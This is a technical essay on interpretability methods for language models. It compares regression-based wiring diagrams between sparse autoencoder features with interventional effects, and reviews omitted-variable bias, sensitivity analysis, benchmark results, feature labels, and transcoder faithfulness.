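If the four words are equally common, regressing the later feature on the other two gives a coefficient of 1 for the general feature and 0.5 for the "animal" feature. The "animal" feature has zero correlation with the later feature, but it gets an edge because it partly makes up for the general feature being inactive on "snake". Adding the "snake" feature to the regression reduces this false edge to zero, but a penalty can remove the "snake" feature again if the word is rare. One rare word would matter little, but a general feature may be inactive on many rare words.

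A correct edge from "snake" can look like a mistake because the label describes only part of what the feature contributes. Under absorption, the "snake" feature's direction in the activation includes the direction for "starts with S", so ablating "snake" does lower the later feature on that word.

### Thresholds and other curvature

A threshold in the later feature causes a different error, because no single slope describes the feature's response. Suppose a later JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1, and its input $x$ takes the values 0, 0.8 and 1.6 equally often. The regression slope is 1.

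| $x$ | Later feature | After adding 0.1 to $x$ | After adding 0.4 to $x$ | After removing $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Average change | – | 0.03 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| Change predicted by regression | – | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

The slope overestimates the effects of the small shift and of removal, but underestimates the effect of the larger shift, which moves the middle input across the threshold. These errors occur even though the regression omits no common cause and the recordings are exact.

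Attention and normalisation also make the response nonlinear. When the regression includes several features, it can attribute this nonlinearity to an irrelevant feature and produce a false edge from it, as happened with $y = x_1^2$.

### Controlling for the wrong feature

Missing features cause bias, but Cinelli and Hazlett warn that adding variables indiscriminately can also create bias or make it worse.

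One danger is a variable that lies downstream of the cause. Controlling for a feature on the route from $x_1$ to $y$ gives the direct effect instead of the total one. If the downstream feature also shares a hidden cause with $y$, even the direct effect comes out wrong. Let $x_1$ and $u$ be independent with variance 1, and let

$$x_2 = x_1 + u, \qquad y = u.$$

Changing $x_1$ or $x_2$ has no effect on $y$. Regressing $y$ on $x_1$ alone correctly gives a coefficient of zero. But $u = x_2 - x_1$, so a regression on both features fits perfectly with coefficients of $-1$ for $x_1$ and $1$ for $x_2$. The coefficient for $x_1$ is negative because, among inputs with the same $x_2$, a larger $x_1$ means a smaller $u$. The Lasso also wrongly gives both features nonzero coefficients. With the penalty scaled as in the earlier example from Zhao and Yu, they are $-0.7$ and $0.8$ at $\lambda = 0.2$.

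CircuitLasso's neuron diagrams use all the earlier blocks as predictors, so this can happen in them if $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ are in successive blocks and $u$ reaches both $x_2$ and $y$ through a part of the residual stream that the diagram omits. It doesn't happen in the SAE feature diagrams because all their predictors come from one layer, so none is downstream of another.

Controlling for a variable can add bias even if the variable isn't downstream. In the first example, where $x = u + e$ and $y = 0.2x + u$, suppose $u$ is still missing but the diagram has a node for $e$. Then $y = 1.2x - e$, so the coefficient of $x$ rises from 0.7 to 1.2. Holding $e$ fixed leaves only the variation in $x$ that comes from $u$, which is the part that causes the bias. Double selection is vulnerable to this if a common cause is missing, because its first step selects controls that predict $x$, and $e$ predicts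 $x$.

### An exact formula for the gap

Guo and colleagues prove an identity (their Theorem 1) that splits the difference between the regression coefficient and the interventional effect into three terms. It covers linear regressions on any set of readings from the activation, but the version with one reading is enough to explain it.

Let the regression read a single number $s = a\cdot H$ from the activation $H$, and let $\bar u$ be the average of the edit $\Delta(H)$ over the recorded inputs. (It has nothing to do with the hidden feature $u$.) The edit changes $s$ by $a\cdot\bar u$ on average, so the regression predicts that the output will change by

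$$\rho = (a\cdot\bar u)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, F(H))}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

The theorem compares this prediction with the attribution, which is the first-order effect of the edit:

$$\alpha = E[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)].$$

Two more quantities connect them. One is the average gradient, $\gamma = E[\nabla F(H)]$. The other is the change in the whole activation that usually accompanies the change in $s$ on recorded inputs:

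$$v = (a\cdot\bar u)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

The gap then splits as

$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{(\rho - v\cdot\gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar u)\cdot\gamma}_{\text{omitted-variable term}} - \underbrace{E[(\Delta(H) - \bar u)\cdot(\nabla F(H) - \gamma)]}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}}.$$

The algebra is short. The last expectation equals $\alpha - \bar u\cdot\gamma$, and everything except $\rho$ and $\alpha$ cancels.

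The Stein residual measures curvature as the difference between the slope the regression fits across inputs and the network's average local slope along the same pattern of change. It is zero if the output is linear in the activation, apart from a constant, or if the activations are Gaussian with a full-rank covariance.

The omitted-variable term depends on the difference between $v$, the pattern that accompanies $s$ in the recordings, and $\bar u$, the change that the edit makes. In the first example of this section, $v$ raises $x$ by 1 and $u$ by 0.5, while the edit raises only $x$. The average gradient is 0.2 for $x$ and 1 for $u$, so the term is 0.5, which is the entire bias. The term is zero whenever this difference has no first-order effect on the output on average. This happens, for example, when the regression includes the whole activation and the activation's covariance has full rank.

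The edit-gradient covariance is zero for steering and $-\mathrm{Cov}(z, \Gamma)$ for ablation. The latter is the negative covariance between a feature's activation and the output's sensitivity to that feature, the same term that appeared in the earlier comparison of the two edits.

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each term, and two of them are the identical coordinates and the quadratic output from earlier. The last column here adds the actual average effect of the edit:

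| Activation | Output | Edit | $\rho$ | $\alpha$ | Nonzero term | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ or $1$ | $H^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | Stein residual, $-2$ | 4 |
| $(X, X)$ | $H_2$ | add 1 to $H_1$ | 1 | 0 | omitted variable, 1 | 0 |
| 0 or 2 | $H^2/4$ | set $H$ to 0 | $-0.5$ | $-1$ | covariance, $-0.5$ | $-0.5$ |

In the last row, the regression predicts the ablation exactly, and the attribution is wrong by a factor of two. The theorem measures the distance from a first-order estimate, so a large gap doesn't always mean the regression is wrong about the real edit. Finding out which of the two is closer requires running the intervention.

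Measurement error has no separate term. The example with 0.43 and 0.29 is linear and the edit is fixed, so the omitted-variable term includes all of the false edge of 0.29. That term also includes the bias from controlling for the wrong feature.

The theorem is about ordinary least squares, so a wiring diagram fitted with the Lasso has additional errors from the penalty. The theorem also assumes a smooth output, such as the log-probability of an answer, which Guo and colleagues study. An SAE feature with a JumpReLU threshold isn't smooth. When such a feature is the target, one can apply the theorem to its value before the threshold, but has to test the effect of the jump separately.

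The three terms cannot be computed from recordings alone, because of the non-identification result in Proposition 1. Computing them takes one backward pass per input, which already gives the attribution, so the terms are useful for diagnosis. A large Stein residual is a reason to try a nonlinear fit, while a large omitted-variable term is a reason to look for missing features or token positions. In the language models that Guo and colleagues tested, both terms were of the same order of magnitude as the coefficient.

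### How strong must an omitted feature be to overturn an edge?

Economists and political scientists usually can't compute a gradient or repeat history with one variable changed. Instead, they use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an omitted variable would have to be to change the conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey of refugees from Darfur. Within a village, people who were injured in attacks held more favourable attitudes towards peace. A critic could object that people near the centre of a village were more likely to be hit and may have had different attitudes anyway. Sensitivity analysis can show how strongly location would have to be related to both injury and attitudes to change the conclusion, but not whether the objection is true.

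Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, express the bias through two shares of variance. Let $R_x^2$ be the share of the variance of $x$ that the omitted variable explains, beyond what the included variables explain. Let $R_y^2$ be the same share for $y$, with $x$ also in the regression. Then

$$|\text{bias}| = \sqrt{\frac{R_y^2\,R_x^2}{1-R_x^2}}\;\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x},$$

where $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_x$ are the standard deviations of what the regressions without the omitted variable leave unexplained. In the first example $R_x^2 = 0.5$, $R_y^2 = 1$, $\sigma_y = \sqrt{0.5}$ and $\sigma_x = \sqrt{2}$, which gives the correct bias of 0.5.

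Their robustness value summarises this in one number. If $p$ is the share of the remaining variance of $y$ that $x$ explains, and $f^2 = p/(1-p)$, it is

$$RV = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right).$$

An omitted variable with both shares below $RV$ cannot reduce the coefficient to zero. If the omitted variable explains all the remaining variance of $y$, it needs to explain only a share $p$ of the variance of $x$ to reduce the coefficient to zero.

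| Edge | Coefficient | True effect | $RV$ | Share $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \to y$ with $y = 0.2x + u$ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| $x \to y$ with $y = u$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| an edge that explains 1% of $y$ | – | – | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The second edge is false even though its robustness value is 0.62. The omitted $u$ explains exactly half the variance of $x$ and all the variance of $y$ that $x$ leaves unexplained, which is just enough to bring the edge's coefficient to zero.

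For a neural network, the relevant case is the extreme one, where the omitted variables together explain everything that remains of $y$, so $R_y^2 = 1$. Whatever a regression leaves unexplained in a network must come from omitted activations or from curvature, whereas a survey answer depends partly on chance. Cinelli and colleagues show that their formula gives the maximum bias from many omitted variables together, including nonlinear ones, so it covers both sources. In this case, an edge is safe only if the omitted variables together explain less of the earlier feature than that feature explains of the later one. In a diagram with many parents per feature, most parents explain very little of the later feature, so their edges can be overturned even if the omitted variables explain very little of the parent.

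Researchers judge whether an omitted variable of a given strength is plausible by comparing it with a recorded variable, the benchmark. In Darfur, attackers singled out women for sexual violence, so arguably no omitted variable is as closely related to being harmed as gender. For a wiring diagram, the benchmark could be the recorded feature most closely related to $x$. Cinelli and colleagues warn that copying the benchmark's two shares into the formula can seriously underestimate the bias, and they derive corrected bounds.

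Another common check is to add controls and see whether the coefficient moves. Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, argues that one must also look at how much the controls improve the fit. For example, the noisy control for $u$ lowered the coefficient from 0.70 to 0.53, but it explained only another 0.17 of the variance of $y$ and left 0.33 unexplained. If explaining the rest lowered the coefficient at the same rate, it would fall by a further 0.33, to the correct value of 0.2. The extrapolation is exact here because the control and the part it misses both come from $u$. De Luca, Magnus and Peracchi (2019), in *Comments on “Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability”*, connect Oster's approach with another one for poorly measured confounders.

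Oster's coefficient of proportionality turns this into a threshold. As *Quantifying Sensitivity to Selection on Unobservables* (2023) explains, it measures how strong selection on unobserved variables would have to be, relative to selection on the observed ones, to reduce the effect to zero. Even when the coefficient is large, much weaker selection may be enough to reverse the effect's sign. The comparison also works only if the observed variables are a good guide to the unobserved ones, which is doubtful for an SAE. Training selects for features that best reduce the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, so what the dictionary leaves out is not a random sample of what the network uses.

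### What reconstruction error reveals about an edge

Researchers routinely report the total size of one omitted variable, the reconstruction error. In the SAEs that Guo and colleagues used, it ranged from 4.5% of the variance for Gemma-2-9B to 27.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The coefficient for an individual edge can still be biased when this percentage is low, because the bias depends on how much the error affects the later feature and how closely the error correlates with the earlier one.

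Suppose an activation has a total variance of 10, of which the error accounts for 1. Feature $f$ also has variance 1 and no influence on the later quantity $g$, which depends only on the error, with some weight. The reconstruction error is 10% in every row:

| Weight of the error in $g$ | Correlation of the error with $f$ | Coefficient of $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
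| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Unlike economists, interpretability researchers can record this omitted variable, which in GPT-2 small is 768 numbers per token. Researchers can add these numbers to a regression that predicts $f$ from the other included features and see how much more of $f$ the regression then explains. The result estimates $R_x^2$ for the reconstruction error. If it is below the edge's share $p$, adjusting linearly for the error cannot reduce the edge to zero. The estimate needs held-out inputs, since 768 random numbers would by chance explain about 9% of the variance in a sample of 8,551 sentences, which could wrongly push the estimate above a weak edge's $p$.

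In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) treat the information that a model loses when it converts text into numbers as an omitted variable, and bound the resulting error in estimates of the model's performance on new kinds of text. The bound depends on how much the lost information would explain. The data don't determine this, so they have to choose plausible values by comparison with observed variables. The problem is easier with an SAE, because the original activation is available and the lost part can be measured directly.

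Even so, a small $R_x^2$ for the reconstruction error at the recorded positions rules out only one reason the edge's coefficient might differ from the interventional effect. The later feature may still depend on the error nonlinearly, or on features at other tokens, and its response to the recorded features may also be nonlinear.

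## How large are the disagreements measured in language models?

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits, so researchers can check a regression diagram directly against the true circuit. Yin and colleagues ran CircuitLasso on its 16 main synthetic cases and on a more realistic one, in which the model names the person who receives an object. They scored each recovered graph by its structural Hamming distance, the number of wrong edges plus the number of missing ones.

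On this benchmark, CircuitLasso, which uses only recordings, did about as well as EAP-IG and EAP, which estimate the effects of interventions. The mean distance over the 17 tasks was 3.16 for CircuitLasso, 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. CircuitLasso and EAP-IG had the same score on 11 of the 16 synthetic cases and differed by at most one error on the other five. The nonlinear version of CircuitLasso had the lowest mean distance, 2.84.

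But three errors is a lot for circuits this small. Nine of the 16 synthetic circuits have only two edges. A graph with no edges is a useful baseline because its distance equals the number of true edges. Yin and colleagues don't report this baseline. The mean distances below are calculated from their results for the 16 synthetic cases. Precision is the share of recovered edges that are real, and recall is the share of real edges recovered.

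| Graph | Mean distance | Wrong edges per case | Missing edges per case | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 3.31 | 0 | 3.31 | – | 0 |
| EAP | 3.08 | 0.85 | 2.23 | 0.514 | 0.299 |
| CircuitLasso | 2.35 | 0.44 | 1.90 | 0.705 | 0.398 |
| EAP-IG | 2.19 | 0.54 | 1.65 | 0.852 | 0.491 |

CircuitLasso makes 29% fewer errors than a graph with no edges, EAP-IG 34% fewer and EAP 7% fewer. All three methods mostly fail by missing real edges.

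CircuitLasso's lower precision is largely due to how empty results are scored. It returned no edges in three cases, and each counts as zero precision in the average. On the other 13 cases, its precision averages 0.87, compared with 0.86 for EAP-IG. All of its wrong edges come from two circuits. In one, which has eight true edges, it returned seven edges, and only two were correct. In the other, which has three true edges, it returned two, and both were wrong. On both circuits, EAP-IG returned as many wrong edges and missed as many true ones, so these errors are probably not specific to regression.

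For CircuitLasso's mean over all 17 tasks to be 3.16, it must have made about 16 errors on the realistic task. The same arithmetic gives about 16 for EAP-IG but 12 for EAP, which did worst on the synthetic cases.

Regression has some advantages on InterpBench that it lacks on SAE features. The nodes are model components such as attention heads and MLPs, so no feature can split into near-copies and no dictionary leaves out part of the activation. CircuitLasso also used both the clean prompts and the corrupted ones that EAP needs for patching, so its data included deliberate contrasts that ordinary text may lack. Because the distance only counts edges, a graph with the right edges but badly wrong weights would get a perfect score.

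### Feature diagrams on CoLA and Bias-in-Bios

Nobody knows the true circuit between SAE features in GPT-2 small, so Yin and colleagues instead tested their CoLA diagram by measuring its faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit's features are kept (ideally 1), and completeness is how much remains when those features are removed (ideally 0). The behaviour was the difference between the probabilities of "acceptable" and "unacceptable". When they ablated features inside GPT-2, their circuits scored about as well as those of SHIFT, the intervention-based method.

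This tests the choice of features but not the edges, since two diagrams with the same features and completely different edges would get identical scores. The paper's edge ablations don't fill this gap, because they took place inside the fitted linear model. A small subset of edges determines that model's prediction, but this could be true even if none of those edges matched an influence in GPT-2.

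The authors could recognise the edge from "hunger/thirst" to "-self" as spurious because the two labels are unrelated. A false edge between features with related labels would have looked real.

In the example sentence, "He said that himself was hungry", word order alone rules this edge out, because a feature active at "hungry" cannot influence anything at the earlier token "himself". Checking whether the upstream feature's tokens ever precede the downstream feature's would catch some false edges without any intervention.

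The other feature-level test uses Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. In the training set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can learn to rely on gender. The test set is balanced, so relying on gender no longer works. Yin and colleagues regressed profession on the SAE features of one layer, looked for gender-related features among those with large coefficients, and set them to zero. With Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on the balanced set rose from 70.8% to 81.5%, and to 96.9% after they retrained the classifier on the remaining features. SHIFT reached 77.1% before retraining and 96.0% after.

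This result is useful for anyone who wants a less biased classifier, but it provides little evidence about influences inside Gemma. The researchers zeroed the features in the input to their own linear classifier and did not change Gemma's computation. In a linear classifier, a coefficient is by definition the effect of changing that input, so regression and intervention cannot disagree. The fit also contains no edges between features.

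### Has anyone tested the edges between features?

A search of arXiv found no study that fits regression edges between SAE features and then checks them by changing the earlier feature in the model. Kaneko and colleagues train features in one layer to predict those in the next. They remove the one to eight most active features in a layer and measure the change in the model's output distribution, but they check the links between features by asking a language model whether a feature and its strongest successor express the same concept. This checks only the features' labels, so it can miss false edges between features with related labels, which are the hardest to notice.

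*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) comes closer, because it measures how later features respond when one earlier feature is set to zero. Five of its public pairs of dictionaries are TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token. In these pairs, zeroing the earlier feature changed which later features were active in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared size of the change.

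A regression slope describes a gradual response, so it summarises this kind of switching poorly. In a pair of SAEs with ReLU encoders, some feature crossed zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change, so a slope may summarise the response better there. Yin and colleagues describe their GPT-2 dictionary as using ReLU.

### Regression coefficients against gradients and steering

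The most thorough measurements are of effects on a model's answer rather than on later features. Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public SAE at one layer near the middle. Their eleven tasks range from naming a country's capital to subtracting two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and another 1,755 for the measurements.

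When the regression pooled all the prompts of a task, instead of keeping to groups with the same answer and length, differences between these groups typically made up 63 to 82% of the coefficient. A pooled coefficient thus mostly reflects differences between prompts that call for different answers or have different lengths. CircuitLasso pools sentences of every length.

For each feature and task, the regression has one predictor, the activation's component along the feature's direction at the final token. The target is the log-probability of the correct answer. The attribution is the average gradient of that log-probability along the same direction. The features in this table are ones that an importance score based on recorded activations had selected:

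| Model | Feature–task pairs | Attribution as a share of the coefficient (median) | The same share if noise were the only difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 22.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 17.0% |

The fitted coefficient is typically 22 to 36 times the effect of a small edit, but sampling noise may inflate this ratio (last column). A coefficient fitted within groups of at most eleven prompts can be large by chance. Guo and colleagues simulated the case where every true coefficient equals the attribution and found that noise alone would make the coefficients look 4 to 15 times too large.

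In every model, the observed median was lower than all 20,000 simulated medians, so the gap is real, but it is probably smaller than the headline figure. The evidence for individual features is often weak, as tests established a difference between coefficient and attribution for only 227 of the 756 pairs.

The coefficient and the attribution had opposite signs in 22 to 36% of pairs, but noise alone would produce opposite signs in about 39 to 45%. The 141 pairs in which both quantities clearly differ from zero give a better measure of disagreement. The signs differed in 27 of them, or about one in five.

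People usually read a wiring diagram by starting from its largest weights, and a further experiment followed that practice more closely. For each task, Guo and colleagues took the ten features with the largest coefficients on the selection prompts, then steered with each by a quarter of a standard deviation on the other prompts. Refitted on those other prompts, the coefficients were at the median about 130 to 400 times the measured effects. In the noise simulation for these features, the factor was 33 to 100. The attribution had the right sign for all 380 features and was almost exactly the right size.

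This accuracy is unsurprising because the attribution is a derivative and the edits were tiny, typically changing the answer's probability by less than a tenth of one percent. When the researchers steered by as much as a feature's highest recorded activation, the attribution still had the right sign for 93 to 98% of features, compared with 50 to 83% for the coefficient. At five times that size, the attribution became unreliable too. It was off by more than half for 39 to 74% of features, depending on the model and how the features were chosen, though it was still closer than the coefficient for at least 95% of them.

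### Predicting ablations

Guo and colleagues also ablated features one at a time at every token except the first. Among ablations that changed the answer's log-probability, the gradient for the same prompt predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97% of cases. The regression predicted it correctly in 17 to 35%, which is worse than guessing.

This figure is low partly because the regression misses features that are inactive at the final token, and the scoring counts a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. Of the 331 feature–task pairs where the regression's prediction and the attribution were both large enough to matter, 217 (about two-thirds) had matching signs. Even then, the regression overstated the attribution by a median factor of 7.5 to 11.

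Guo and colleagues also tested averaging features over tokens, as CircuitLasso does. When they regressed the answer on a feature's average activation over the prompt, the regression no longer missed features active only at earlier tokens. But it still overstated the ablation's attribution, typically by a factor of 6 to 18, and had the opposite sign in 16 to 52% of cases.

Each of these regressions uses a single feature as the predictor, while CircuitLasso fits thousands together. Extra predictors can change a coefficient a great deal. When Guo and colleagues added the same feature's values at other tokens, the coefficient for the final token changed sign in 108 of 361 pairs, although the edit's effect did not change. The new sign could be a better or worse guide to that effect.

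The route from a middle layer to the answer also passes through half the network. An edge between neighbouring layers spans much less computation, so a linear fit may be more accurate for such an edge. For both reasons, the 2.8 to 4.6% does not give an error rate for CircuitLasso edges.

### Do large coefficients at least pick out the important features?

Yin and colleagues use their weights only to rank dependencies, and the ranking would not change if every coefficient were ten times too large.

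Guo and colleagues tested whether different rankings could identify the feature with the largest effect per unit when each feature was steered by its highest recorded activation. They used 28 combinations of model and task, each with at least two selected features. Ranking by coefficient put the right feature first in 1 combination and ranking by attribution did so in 16, while random choice would be right in about 3. When they steered the features five times as far, none of the rankings was much better than chance. Attribution had an advantage because it came from the same prompts as the steering effects.

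Their test on held-out prompts avoids that problem and gives a more hopeful picture of regression. For each task they removed up to ten features at once and measured the average change in the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations:

| How the features were chosen | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single-feature coefficients | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
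| Importance score | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |

Removing the features with the largest coefficients had almost no effect. One reason is that these features seem to have been rarely active on the held-out prompts, and even a feature with a large coefficient contributes nothing on inputs where it is inactive.

The importance score that chose the features in the earlier experiments also uses only recordings, yet it did far better. It starts from a regression on all the common features together, averaged over tokens, and then accounts for the correlations among them. In Gemma-2-2B it beat the attribution, but over all the tasks the difference between the two was too uncertain to say which was better. This score is more like CircuitLasso than the single-feature coefficient is. A joint regression may therefore find a useful set of features even when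 its individual weights are poor, though the experiment doesn't show which feature drives which.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods that choose the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour, and it too found that picking the top of a statistical ranking was suboptimal across tasks. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, which fits the idea that an SAE splits one concept over several features. Keeping only the highest-scoring features can easily leave out related ones that also contribute to the behaviour.

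### Feature labels against ablation and steering

Readers judge whether an edge is plausible by the labels of the features it connects. Most labels are based on the texts that activate a feature, so they describe what activates it rather than how it affects the model. Several studies have compared the two.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each feature an input score, based on the tokens that activate it, and an output score, based on its effect on what the model generates. One feature, with an input score of 0.82, responds strongly to tokens such as "primary". When it is used to steer at high strength, the model repeats "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". Steering with it doesn't make the model write about primary things. Features with high output scores and low input scores steered better and gave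 more fluent text.

In a wiring diagram, this feature's label would suggest edges to features about importance or rank, but its actual effect is to predict a following word. Readers who judge its outgoing edges by the label could therefore reject correct edges or accept incorrect ones.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ask a related question in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They take a probe direction that changes the model's behaviour when edited and test whether the SAE features closest to it carry the effect. Guo and colleagues cite this paper and work by Arad and colleagues as evidence that activations need not predict the effects of interventions.

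SAEs with more interpretable features tend to be only slightly better for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and gave each one two scores. The interpretability score measured how well a language model could describe each feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The steering score measured how well steering with the features brought a concept into the output while keeping the text fluent and responsive to the instruction. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30. If two of these SAEs were picked at random, the more interpretable one would be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

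The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and SAEs with 160 or more showed no reliable link. It also disappeared when Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token distribution when amplified. Selecting features this way improved steering by 52.5% over selecting them by Arad and colleagues' output score. Both methods select features by their effect on the model's output.

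A single label may also not be enough to describe a feature's effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which steering effects varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes opposed the intended direction. It proposes measuring how consistent a feature's effects are across contexts before treating the feature as one thing. A single regression weight averages over those contexts.

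Simple labels predict the effects of interventions better. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested features tied to a single word. Removing such a feature should make the model less likely to produce that word. They ablated these features in every layer of seven model-SAE combinations, and ablated other features of similar strength as controls. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, ablating the single-word features lowered the corresponding word's score significantly more than ablating the controls did.

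But the effects were often small. For numbers and digits, 58% of the features changed the word's score by more than 0.1, but for ordinary nouns only 13% did. The researchers had also picked the features by comparing their decoder directions with the model's word embeddings. This criterion is based on the weights, so the result only partly supports labels based on activations.

A feature's direction can also closely match the concept it is labeled with even though the feature never responds to that concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) built a toy model with known concepts and trained SAEs on it. It counted a concept as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the concept's direction, ignoring the sign. Of the 22 concepts recovered by a poorly trained SAE, 17 had a matching feature that was never active when the concept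 was present. For a well-trained SAE, this was true of 2 out of 22.

The cases in the well-trained SAE arise when the network stores two concepts in opposite directions. One feature then matches both, but it can respond to only one because activations can't be negative. Ablating the feature has no effect on the other concept, but steering with it can still control that concept, so the two tests disagree about the same label. Bal repeated the audit with 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of those was inactive. That is too few matches to estimate a rate for real models.

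Results from one dictionary may not carry over to another. Cho and colleagues compared two families of SAEs on the same Gemma models, using 627 matched pairs of features for the same words. The families differed clearly in how much an ablation disturbed the predictions read from later layers. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a late feature lowered its word's score 13 to 30 times as much as ablating an early one, but ablating an early feature affected the layers after it far more. Tests that measure only the final output can therefore miss much of what early features do, and most edges in a wiring diagram begin at early features.

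## Do transcoders and the network's own weights give a more reliable diagram?

Regression uses only recorded activations. Researchers also have the network's weights, which fully determine how each part responds to what earlier parts wrote. The main obstacle to calculating edges from the weights is the MLP. A feature before an MLP influences a feature after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so no single number in the weights gives the strength of the edge. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP with features that each read one direction and write another. The dot product of the direction one feature writes and the direction a later feature reads gives an edge between them. But researchers first have to fit the transcoder to recorded activations.

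### A transcoder is a regression too

If $x$ is an MLP's input at one token and $y$ is its output, a transcoder predicts

$$\hat y = b + \sum_i d_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + c_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ reads and $d_i$ is the direction it writes. Training minimises $\|y-\hat y\|^2$ plus a penalty on active features, over many recorded pairs of $x$ and $y$. A transcoder is therefore a sparse nonlinear regression of a layer's output on its input. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

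This regression avoids two of CircuitLasso's problems. An MLP processes each token separately, so $x$ contains everything that influences $y$ and no common cause is missing. The ReLUs also let it fit a curved response. But a good fit shows only that the transcoder and the MLP agree on inputs like the recorded ones. The transcoder may reach the same outputs by a different mechanism.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that a transcoder's description can be false because it describes a computation, whereas an SAE describes what an activation contains, and a poor choice of features makes that description harder to use but not false. He thinks the problem is limited because each transcoder replaces a single step and has to reproduce the real activations after it. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory has to match after every operation are probably the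 same program.

Some direct evidence favours transcoders. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time, so the true units were known. They fitted a transcoder and an SAE of exactly the right size and sparsity to one layer. On average, a real neuron's output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with the closest transcoder feature and 0.465 with the closest SAE feature. The transcoder was clearly better, but its directions still matched the real ones only roughly, even though it missed only about 1% of the output's variation.

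### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's toy model shows how a different mechanism can arise. The layer to imitate computes absolute values, with two neurons for each coordinate:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each coordinate of the input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. Trained on such data, a transcoder finds the two-neuron solution. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear again and again. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ and writes $p$:

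$$p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

The real layer has no such unit, but adding it lowers the transcoder's sparsity penalty. Handling $p$ correctly takes three active features, which add 3 to the penalty if each has an activation of 1 and a decoder direction of length 1. The memorising feature alone adds $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73. Olah's penalty comes closer to counting active features, which makes the reduction larger. He found that memorisation depended on the product of how often $p$ was repeated and how strong the penalty was.

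The output at $p$ is correct, but the edges are wrong. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and suppose that the ordinary features stay inactive at $p$, as they did in his experiment. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the real layer and the transcoder have the Jacobians

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

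Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 changes only $y_1$ in the real layer. In the transcoder it raises all three outputs by 0.1, so a diagram would show six edges that don't exist in the real layer.

### Jacobian matching

The remedy that Olah tried is to penalise the difference between the two Jacobians during training:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2.$$

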